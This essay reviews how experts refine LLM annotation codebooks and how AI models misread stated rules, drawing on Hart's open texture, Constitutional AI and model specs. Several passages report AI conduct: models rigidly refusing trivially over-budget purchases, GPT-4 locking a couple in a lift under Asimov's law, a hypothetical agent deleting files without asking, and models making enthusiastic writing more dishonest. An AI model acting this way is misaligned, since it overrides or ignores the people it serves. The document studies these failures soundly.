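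For the labelling task, each expert read 60 contested remarks in context, chose a label for each and wrote down why. They didn't see the models' votes. The system picked remarks that covered as many different competing labels as possible, so that the experts wouldn't have to answer repeatedly about the same confusion. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook, with instructions to take rules only from the experts' reasons, but it could quote the contested remarks as examples of borderline cases.

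### What each kind of answer achieved

The original six models then labelled the 4,032 test remarks with each codebook. The researchers combined the six votes in eight ways and averaged the results. The table gives the accuracy, the F1 score on the ten labels that had caused the most disagreement, and the average time each expert spent.

| Codebook | Labels open to revision | Accuracy | F1, most contested labels | Hours per expert |
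|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | none | 53.4% | 0.295 | – |
| Rewritten by AI alone | 30 | 53.1% | 0.323 | 0 |
| Edited rules, other labels unchanged | 12 | 52.0% | 0.263 | 0.9 |
| Edited rules, other labels rewritten by AI | 30 | 53.7% | 0.346 | 0.9 |
| Answers to questions | 12 | 58.0% | 0.432 | 3.0 |
| Answers to questions, applied more widely | 25 | 60.5% | 0.526 | 3.0 |
| Labels with reasons | 24 | 64.9% | 0.568 | 2.8 |
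| Experts' own codebook | 30 | 57.8% | 0.429 | six-month project |

Editing made almost no difference. Labels with reasons raised accuracy by 11.5 points and beat the experts' own codebook under all eight ways of combining votes. Most of the improvement came where the models had disagreed. On the ten least contested labels, F1 rose only from 0.660 to 0.727 with labels and reasons, and to 0.674 with the best version from answers.

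Labelling also took less mental effort, which the experts rated at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5 for editing and 7 for answering questions. Answering a question took about five minutes, while giving a label with an explanation took just under three.

The experts still liked labelling least, and expected the codebook based on their answers to work slightly better than the one based on their labels. They saw one clear advantage in the questions, which brought up distinctions between labels that they hadn't considered. One expert was amazed at how deeply the questions made her think, even though she had helped write the codebook. A team still working out what its labels should mean might therefore prefer the questions, despite the lower accuracy.

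### Why a case may help

People often find out what their criteria are by applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people grade the outputs of language models and found that they had to grade some outputs before they could state the criteria they needed for grading. Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones as they graded, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. The tutoring experts had already judged thousands of remarks, so this probably affected them less than it would affect newcomers.

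Pairing an expert's reason with a case also limits how a model can misread the reason. Suppose an expert writes that a hint "leaves the student something to work out". That could describe nearly any question a tutor asks, but when it is attached to the remark "Try dividing both sides by 3", a model can tell roughly how much the tutor may give away.

However, the case has to come with a verdict. Accuracy was 55.2% when the rewriting model received the contested remarks and the six models' reasoning along with the experts' answers, and 56.2% when it received only the answers. Models were also poor at supplying the missing verdicts. In a preliminary test on 336 remarks where the experts had first disagreed, the researchers gave each expert's label to a copy of GPT-4o and had the two copies debate. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision 52.1% of the time. Two automatic methods for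 improving the codebook without expert labels made it worse. The revised codebooks scored 48.7% and 51.2% on a smaller test where the early codebook scored 55.0%.

Separate evidence supports relying on cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people and language models moderate Reddit comments and rate the toxicity of posts, using either written guidelines or similar past decisions. Past decisions gave more accurate results than guidelines for four of the five groups whose standards were applied, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for models. The improvement was significant only when the precedents that the person or model had picked as relevant determined the outcome. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) points out that this approach treats past decisions as correct, though stored records may be wrong.

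The tutoring study can't show how much the experts' reasons contributed, because it had no version in which the experts gave only labels. Earlier work on rationales suggests that reasons help, but some of the gain may come from the contested remarks that the rewritten codebook could quote as examples.

### Why editing instructions is difficult

The poor result from editing has a precedent. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write instructions for a model that rated the sentiment of tweets about Covid on a five-point scale. The participants looked at the model's ratings and revised their instructions at least four times. Each person then rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of the instructions against that person's ratings.

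After four revisions, the instructions worked better than the first version for nine people, worse for ten and equally well for one. Average accuracy went from 54.2% to 55.3%, a difference of about half a tweet in 50. The instructions improved for six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round, compared with three of the ten who saw 10 tweets.

Explanations from the model didn't help. Only two of the eight people who saw them improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't see them. The people who saw explanations also gave ratings more like one another's, so they may have been adopting the model's standard instead of expressing their own. These groups are small, and the people who saw explanations happened to start with better instructions. But an expert reviewing a model's proposed codebook entry could be influenced in the same way, whereas the experts who labelled remarks saw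 no model output.

### What the two experts already knew

The 2.8 hours of labelling did not replace six months of work, because all three tasks took place after the mature codebook was finished. By then, each expert estimated having spent about 300 hours on the project. Their reasons drew on what they had learned in that time, so a newcomer's first 60 labels might help much less. The two experts had also decided the correct labels for the test remarks, so the codebook's score partly reflects how well it captured their own views.

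The order of the tasks also favoured labelling. Both experts edited first, answered questions next and labelled last, with one to two weeks between tasks. The researchers gave them different labels each time, but the experts could still get better at explaining the distinctions as they went. One expert wrote that "the quality of my responses changed as I worked".

With the same expert answers, accuracy also rose from 58.0% to 60.5% when the model could revise 25 entries instead of 12. Labels with reasons did even better while changing only 24 entries, so the number of entries can't explain their advantage. However, the two sets of entries were not the same.

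The comparison with the experts' own codebook also needs care, because the experts wrote theirs by hand, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the others, perhaps in a form that is easier for models to apply. Human annotators might do better with the experts' version, but the study didn't test this. The scoring was also a little strict for every codebook, because the experts had accepted more than one label for 6.1% of the test remarks, but only the first one they recorded counted as correct.

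### How much work one answer saves

At 169 minutes for 60 remarks, one expert would need about 310 hours to label all 6,595. The two experts together spent under six hours on the 120 labels and reasons that went into the codebook. The 310-hour estimate is probably too high, because the 60 remarks were unusually hard and a label without a reason takes less time. But even if labeling everything took half that long, the experts spent less than a twenty-fifth of that time on the codebook.

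But models using the best codebook still got 35.1% of the test remarks wrong. At that rate, they would mislabel about 2,300 of the 6,595 remarks, compared with about 3,070 under the early codebook. The 120 answers would prevent about 760 errors, or roughly six per answer.

The saving per answer grows with the number of remarks. In 100,000 remarks of the same kind, the same answers would prevent about 11,500 errors, or nearly 100 each. The models would also make 35,100 errors, and a project that needs almost every label to be right would still have to ask people about a great many individual cases. (The six models date from 2025, and newer ones might start from a higher accuracy.)

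One compromise is to accept the models' labels where they agree and send the rest to experts. On 825 remarks from the start of the project, a majority vote among three models was generally less accurate when the models disagreed more, which suggests that sending disagreements to experts would catch many of the errors.

### Mistakes the models share

Models tend to disagree on the same texts that people disagree on. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models with three human coders, the researchers themselves, on yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes", so the score is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, model disagreement averaged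 0.075 on texts where all three coders agreed and 0.250 on texts where they didn't. A score of 0.250 is about what results when two of the 13 models differ from the rest.

Some of this disagreement came from the codebook. When the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases for one task, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

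Other texts remain ambiguous however clear the rules are. For these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a verdict. If 30 of 100 texts clearly deserve a "yes" and another 10 are ambiguous, the share of "yes" texts is between 30% and 40%.

Agreement among models is limited evidence that they are right, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so disagreement may become a less reliable guide to which cases need an expert as models improve.

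*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. On 14.1% of all questions, the majority was wrong but some model was right. The models disagreed on nearly all the questions the majority got wrong, but the disagreement could be very small. When only one of 15 models dissents, the vote entropy is just 0.09, and a system that asks about the highest-entropy questions first might never reach that one.

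The tutoring experts labelled only remarks where the models disagreed, so they had little chance to notice a rule that all six models misread in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample by hand before concentrating on the texts where models disagree. A random sample can reveal a mistake that every model makes, if the mistake is common enough to appear in the sample.

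## How a stated rule is misread and how the reading can be checked

When several models misread a rule in the same way, comparing their readings does not reveal the mistake. Looking for such mistakes requires a more precise definition of a misreading.

Applying a rule requires deciding what its words cover. Each way of deciding is a *reading*, which is a kind of hypothesis because it gives a verdict on every case. Stating a rule eliminates most hypotheses at once but usually leaves several readings in the version space, so people and models that accept the same rule can still disagree about what it requires.

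### Four readings of one rule

Suppose a company gives its computer agents the rule "Never delete a user's files without asking." The phrase "a user's files" could mean any of these:

- every file on the user's computer
- files in the user's own folders, such as Documents and Pictures
- files the user made or saved
- files whose contents the user couldn't get back

All four readings require the agent to ask before deleting the only copy of the user's thesis. The table shows what they require in four other cases.

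| File | Any file | In user's folders | Made by user | Can't be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary file with unsaved text, which a word processor left in a system folder when it crashed | ask | delete | delete | ask |
| Browser cache in a system folder, which the browser can download again | ask | delete | delete | delete |
| Second copy of a photo, which the user saved in Pictures | ask | ask | ask | delete |
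| Only copy of a draft report, which the agent wrote in Documents | ask | ask | delete | ask |

The four readings conflict on all four cases. Comparing each of the six pairs of readings on each case gives 24 comparisons, and the two readings differ in 13 of them.

Two well-chosen verdicts are enough to identify which of these readings is correct. The agent should start with the temporary file, because the verdict on it splits the readings evenly. If that verdict is "ask", a verdict on the cache separates the two remaining readings, and if it is "delete", a verdict on the draft report does.

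But the company may have had a fifth reading in mind, such as "anything that contains the user's own work". It would then answer "ask" for the temporary file, because the user typed the text, and "delete" for the cache. Both answers also fit the reading about files that can't be recovered, so the agent would adopt that reading and delete the second photo without asking, which the company didn't want. A third question, about the photo, would have exposed the mistake.

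Two other words in the rule are also ambiguous. "Delete" may or may not cover overwriting a file, and "asking" may require a new question each time or one general permission. If each has two readings, the four earlier readings become sixteen, and the agent needs at least four yes/no answers to identify the intended one.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this kind of disagreement into a score. If x is the average judgment of a group of raters on whether a rule permits an action, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the score for that case is

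4x(1 − x),

which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The rule's score is the average over the cases. If we treat the four readings as four raters, the temporary file scores 1 and the other three files score 0.75 each, for an average of 0.81. Adding the thesis, on which all the readings agree, lowers the average to 0.65 although the rule hasn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only between rules that the same raters have applied to the same cases.

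### Open texture

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why rules have this problem. He imagined two fathers taking their sons to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and says this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to guess which details matter, such as which hand to use or whether to put the hat under the seat, while the first seems to know exactly what to do.

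Hart argued that the difference is smaller than it looks. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly excludes cars, but it isn't clear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its *open texture*. In an uncertain case, the wording only identifies the clear cases, and somebody has to decide whether the toy is enough like a car in the respects that matter, which is much the same problem the second boy faces.

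*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller went further, insisting that the language of a rule could never settle a case by itself. His counterexample was an army truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule was meant for it. Similarly, the thesis is no longer a clear case if the user has just told the agent to wipe the computer before selling it. If Fuller is right, an agent needs some idea of a rule's purpose even when the words seem plain.

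### Constitutional AI

A user may notice when an agent misreads a rule and correct it. During training, however, models apply written rules to huge numbers of cases that no person looks at. This practice began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as a way to train an assistant on a short list of written principles. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe its two stages:

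1. A model answers harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
2. The new model writes pairs of answers. A model judges which answer in each pair better follows a randomly chosen principle, and these judgments train the assistant through reinforcement learning.

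Developers have since written much longer documents, called model specifications, which combine broad principles with specific rules. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) describes how developers still commonly state general aims and then train a model to conform to them. Language models supply much of the feedback in this training, so the assistant learns whatever reading of those aims the judging model uses.

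He and colleagues tested how much that reading can vary. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and had five open models judge whether the answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

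Some of this disagreement probably comes from applying rules where they aren't relevant. For example, it's hard to say whether a bread recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Constitutional AI has the same weakness, because it picks principles at random without checking whether they are relevant to the conversation.

### Words that mean something else to the model

A model may follow an instruction reliably while giving one of its words a different meaning from the one the user intended. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) presents a method for finding such words. The method estimates how the model's internal representation of a plain request, such as "write an article about cats", would have to shift for the model to produce the article it writes when asked for an "enthusiastic" one. If two words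 correspond to nearly the same shift, they probably have similar effects on the model's writing.

People then judge pairs of words, for example by saying whether they would expect a request for an enthusiastic article to make it more dishonest. Where the model's pairings contradict people's expectations, the researchers check the model's writing. Llama 3 8B's enthusiastic articles were more dishonest than its plain ones 97% of the time, and its attempts to make a text humorous always made it more demeaning.

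These were small models from 2024, and the pairs were the most suspicious ones the method could find, but the form of the question may be more widely useful. Someone reading a cheerful article could easily miss a false claim in it, but anyone can say that enthusiasm shouldn't involve dishonesty. People can use an abstract answer like this to check how the model reads another abstract answer.

A model's reading can also depend on the wording of the question. The American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that a model asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping answered with an unqualified yes, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. A person who sees only one of these answers can't tell from it that the meaning is disputed.

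### Exceptions nobody stated

Suppose a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and to spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports that 92.3% of 303 people would buy the flour, while a range of language models almost always refused.

People also considered how badly an action would break the rule. When a shop delivered only within a certain distance, 59.6% approved a delivery 0.01 miles beyond the limit, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles beyond it. The models' refusal rates hardly changed with the size of the violation. Telling GPT-4o to consider the consequences didn't help, because it replied that exceeding the budget might upset the friend.

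This is a form of overgeneralization that comes from reading the rule too literally, whereas a chatbot that drops emojis from messages to friends has gone beyond the user's words. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be less rigid. About 40% of people also refused the delivery just outside the limit, so no single list of exceptions would have satisfied everybody.

Fine-tuning OpenAI models on just 50 human explanations from one scenario made their decisions more like people's, both in that scenario and in unrelated ones. Training on yes/no decisions alone was less effective.

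### Rules that conflict

Two rules can each be clear and still require different things. If a chatbot's user has a headache, "be helpful" favours the reply "Take an aspirin", while "refer to experts" favours "See a doctor". Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens in two public collections of paired replies, where people had marked the reply they preferred. They took 21 principles and had GPT-4o decide which reply, if either, each principle favoured. They distinguish three situations:

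- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: different principles favour different replies.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either reply.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the labeled pairs. They can't settle these cases without a ranking, so whoever labels the pairs decides which principle takes priority. Buyl and colleagues worked out the rankings implied by such choices. In one collection, three widely used models ordered between 35% and 53% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators, compared with the 50% expected for two random rankings.

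The human annotators also went against a consensus of the principles 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotators hadn't worked from this list of principles, so they may have cared about something it leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some of the principles favoured.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts in OpenAI's published Model Spec. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as doing a task as instructed and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from twelve models. Five of the models were OpenAI's and were supposed to follow the spec. Three of the twelve, including OpenAI's o3, then judged whether those five had followed it.

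A majority of the judges found that all five answers broke the spec's rules on 9.7% of the requests where OpenAI's models differed most from one another, and on 0.7% of those where the models differed least. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. This happened with some requests about risky research, where helping violated the spec's safety rules and refusing violated its instruction to assume good intentions.

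The judges themselves had trouble with the spec, and any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in it and passed it, but Claude 4 Sonnet decided that leaving out well-established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement. These results show that a detailed specification can leave much for its readers to decide, but not how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

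### Rules their authors would reject

Sometimes the model reads a rule correctly and the person is still unhappy with the result. He et al. describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Because a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, GPT-4 shut the doors on a couple who wanted to go to the lobby and kept them inside. This reading of the law is defensible, but most people who had endorsed the law would probably change their minds after hearing about the couple.

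Hart thought this was unavoidable, because people who make a rule haven't decided what they want in situations they haven't imagined. Somebody who bans vehicles from the park has chosen quiet over cars, but can't choose between quiet and children's toys until the question comes up. Shankar and colleagues observed *criteria drift*, in which people revised their standards as they graded more examples. This is evidence that the same thing happens to people who supervise language models.

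People may also accept a vague rule because each of them can read it in their own way. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, where people had voted on one another's proposals. More ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across the two main camps. In a separate British experiment, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, more people slightly agreed or were neutral, and about the same number disagreed. The result is tentative because the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, but it suggests that making a rule clearer need not reduce support for it.

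### Showing people the disputed cases

The most direct way to check a reading is to find cases where the possible readings differ and ask the person about them. Dong and colleagues generate test cases by giving a language model two similar policies and asking for realistic situations that comply with one and violate the other. An agent could do the same with two readings of a single rule, and would soon find cases like the cache or the second photo.

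Models predict how much people will disagree over a rule better when they apply it to actual cases than when they rate its ambiguity directly. Dong and colleagues had people apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies and ranked the policies by how much people disagreed. When models played the part of different people and judged case by case, their ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with this one. When a model rated how ambiguous each policy was, the correlation was much weaker. On a set of policies designed to sound clear but divide people, or to sound unclear but produce agreement, these direct ratings almost reversed the intended order.

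An agent might also try to confirm its reading with an example, but an easy example doesn't help. The answer to "So I should check with you before deleting your thesis?" is yes under every reading. The agent needs a case where the readings give different answers, or one like the photo, which could show that none of the remaining readings is right.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, showed how rules and examples can each supply information the other leaves out. They asked people and models to sort sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. Two labelled sentences couldn't show whether the animal or the location determined the label. When the instructions named the feature, people were almost always right, and the best model came close. When the instructions left it out, people and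 models could gradually infer it from up to 20 examples, and the best models did better than people.

In the tutoring study, too, the most effective codebook came from experts' verdicts on disputed remarks and their reasons for those verdicts. An agent that asks about the photo should therefore also ask for the reason behind the answer.

### Interpretive rules and clearer wording

Courts reduce disagreement with *canons of interpretation*, general rules about how to read other rules. One canon might favour a rule's literal meaning, and another its purpose. He et al. wrote twelve interpretive instructions of this kind for language models and tested them on the five most disputed rules from the constitution. For each rule, disagreement among the models was at or near its highest when they had no interpretive instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making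 assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

Narrowing the range of permitted readings can increase disagreement in particular cases, although He and colleagues also argue that it can't. Suppose the company adds, "Ignore where a file is stored and who made it." Two of the four readings remain, the one about any file and the one about files that can't be recovered. They agree on the temporary file and the draft report, which is an improvement. But the four readings favoured deleting the cache and asking about the photo by three to one, and the remaining two are evenly split on both. Disagreement falls on average but rises for the cache and the photo.

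The other option is to rewrite the rule. In He and colleagues' system, one model proposes ten new versions at a time, and another applies each version under the twelve interpretive instructions. The system keeps the version that produces the least disagreement and repeats the process until the improvement is negligible. One original rule required every answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Its average disagreement, measured as entropy, was 0.265. A revised version required only that answers not "promote or condone" them, and the figure fell to 0.027.

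A bread recipe clearly satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, which may account for much of the improvement. The new rule also requires less, since it would allow a neutral answer about slavery. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revision didn't think its meaning had changed substantially, but the example shows how a revision can make a rule clearer by changing what it requires. A system that only minimises disagreement could replace the company's rule with "Never delete anything", which is clear but would soon fill the disk. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the reading that a rule's author intended.

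### Keeping a record of decisions

Once a person has decided a disputed case, the system can store the decision as a precedent. Razeghi recommends that developers record why one principle overrode another, as a judge does in a written opinion, so that others can review the decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly proposes that developers add varied examples of how people have applied a principle, because telling a model to be "just" conveys very little. In the moderation experiments with *Case Law Grounding*, past decisions usually guided both people and models better than written guidelines did, which supports this approach.

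A precedent also needs interpreting, and the reason given for it limits how far it extends. If a user keeps the second photo "because it's my own picture", the decision also covers the unsaved text. If the reason is "because I may have edited one of the copies", the decision covers other duplicates but leaves the text undecided.

Changing the model can also make an earlier check unreliable. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), different models that applied the same principles agreed 73% of the time, while repeated votes by one model agreed 81% of the time. Asking a single model for an overall judgment, instead of taking a majority vote over the principles, also gave 73% agreement. Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it. A company that upgrades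 its agent should therefore rerun the stored cases on the new model before relying on its reading of the rules.

The test should also let the agent act freely. Razeghi points out that many evaluations have a model compare prewritten replies, which doesn't measure how often it would ask for clarification, refuse or go ahead when it writes its own. An agent might correctly prefer "May I delete this photo?" to "I've deleted this photo" and still delete the photo without asking during a long task.

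### Where clarification stops

Every clarification contains words that may need clarifying. If the company explains that "a user's files" means files the user couldn't get back, somebody has to decide whether that includes a file with an old backup, or one that a data-recovery firm could restore for $500. Hart observed that canons of interpretation are general rules too and can't provide for their own interpretation. Razeghi likewise argues that adding principles to a list never removes the need to interpret them.

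In practice, the regress can stop because a verdict on a single case settles that case. Once the user has said "Delete this cache", the agent can delete it without further interpretation. General clarifications only have to leave few enough disputed cases for people to decide one by one. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 possible deletions, different readings of the rule give different answers for 1,000 of them, and each clarification settles four-fifths of the remaining disputed cases. Three clarifications leave eight cases, and asking about those directly is probably easier than writing a fourth clarification.

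This works only if people and the agent agree on the clear cases, so that most deletions raise no questions. It also assumes that future files resemble present ones. When the company starts using shared documents, which several people can edit, new questions arise about what counts as "a user's files."

Hart objected to trying to prevent this by settling everything beforehand. Rule-makers would then be deciding "in the dark" about situations they couldn't picture, and might commit themselves to results they would regret. It may be better to clarify what has already caused trouble and have the agent ask whenever the rule can still be read in more than one way. Asking before deleting a file does little harm, because the deletion can usually wait. An agent that must act within seconds needs a default, and choosing one means deciding which mistake is worse.

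### Could the agent predict the answer?

Paul Christiano thinks the difficulty lies more in motivation than in inference, which suggests that much of this machinery may be unnecessary. In his comment on Arbital, he also proposed building systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they ask for clarification. A capable agent could work out for itself that the user would want to be asked about the photo, and would only need the motivation to ask.

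Some evidence supports him. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models' judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, and reliably tracked people's judgments. The flour experiment also supports him. Fifty explanations are too few to teach a model how people feel about exceptions in general, so the training probably brought out knowledge the model already had. And as earlier sections showed, agents often fail to follow rules they can identify correctly.

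But predictions of what people would say are still sometimes unreliable. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on 138 questions based on real insurance contracts and concluded that large-scale pretraining isn't enough to prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning. Dong and colleagues' simulated raters reproduced people's disagreements only moderately well. A model that takes "enthusiastic" to include some dishonesty may also predict that the user wants the article it has written, so checking its own predictions wouldn't reveal the error.

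By Hart's argument, a user who has never considered a certain kind of case may have no settled preference for the agent to predict. The user's answer would be a new decision, and it could depend on which consequences the agent mentions. If the agent acts on its best guess, it makes that decision for the user. When several people share a rule, they may give different answers, and the agent would also have to choose whose answer to predict.

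Motivation and inference are also not entirely separate. Developers instil a motive such as "ask when it matters" through written principles and feedback, but "when it matters" is itself open to interpretation. A model could be strongly motivated to follow its own reading of the phrase and still ask about the wrong things.

To test its predictions, an agent can write down the answer it expects and its confidence before asking a person about a disputed case. The person then answers without seeing either. If 20 randomly chosen predictions are all right, we can be 95% confident that the error rate on such cases is below about 14%. If all of 100 are right, the limit is about 3%. The agent could then ask less often about cases of that kind, especially where a mistake is easy to undo.

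The record would also help tell the two problems apart. If the agent predicted that the user would want to be asked about the photo and deleted it anyway, Christiano's diagnosis fits. If it predicted that the user wouldn't mind, it misread the rule, and stronger motivation to follow that prediction would make the deletion more likely.
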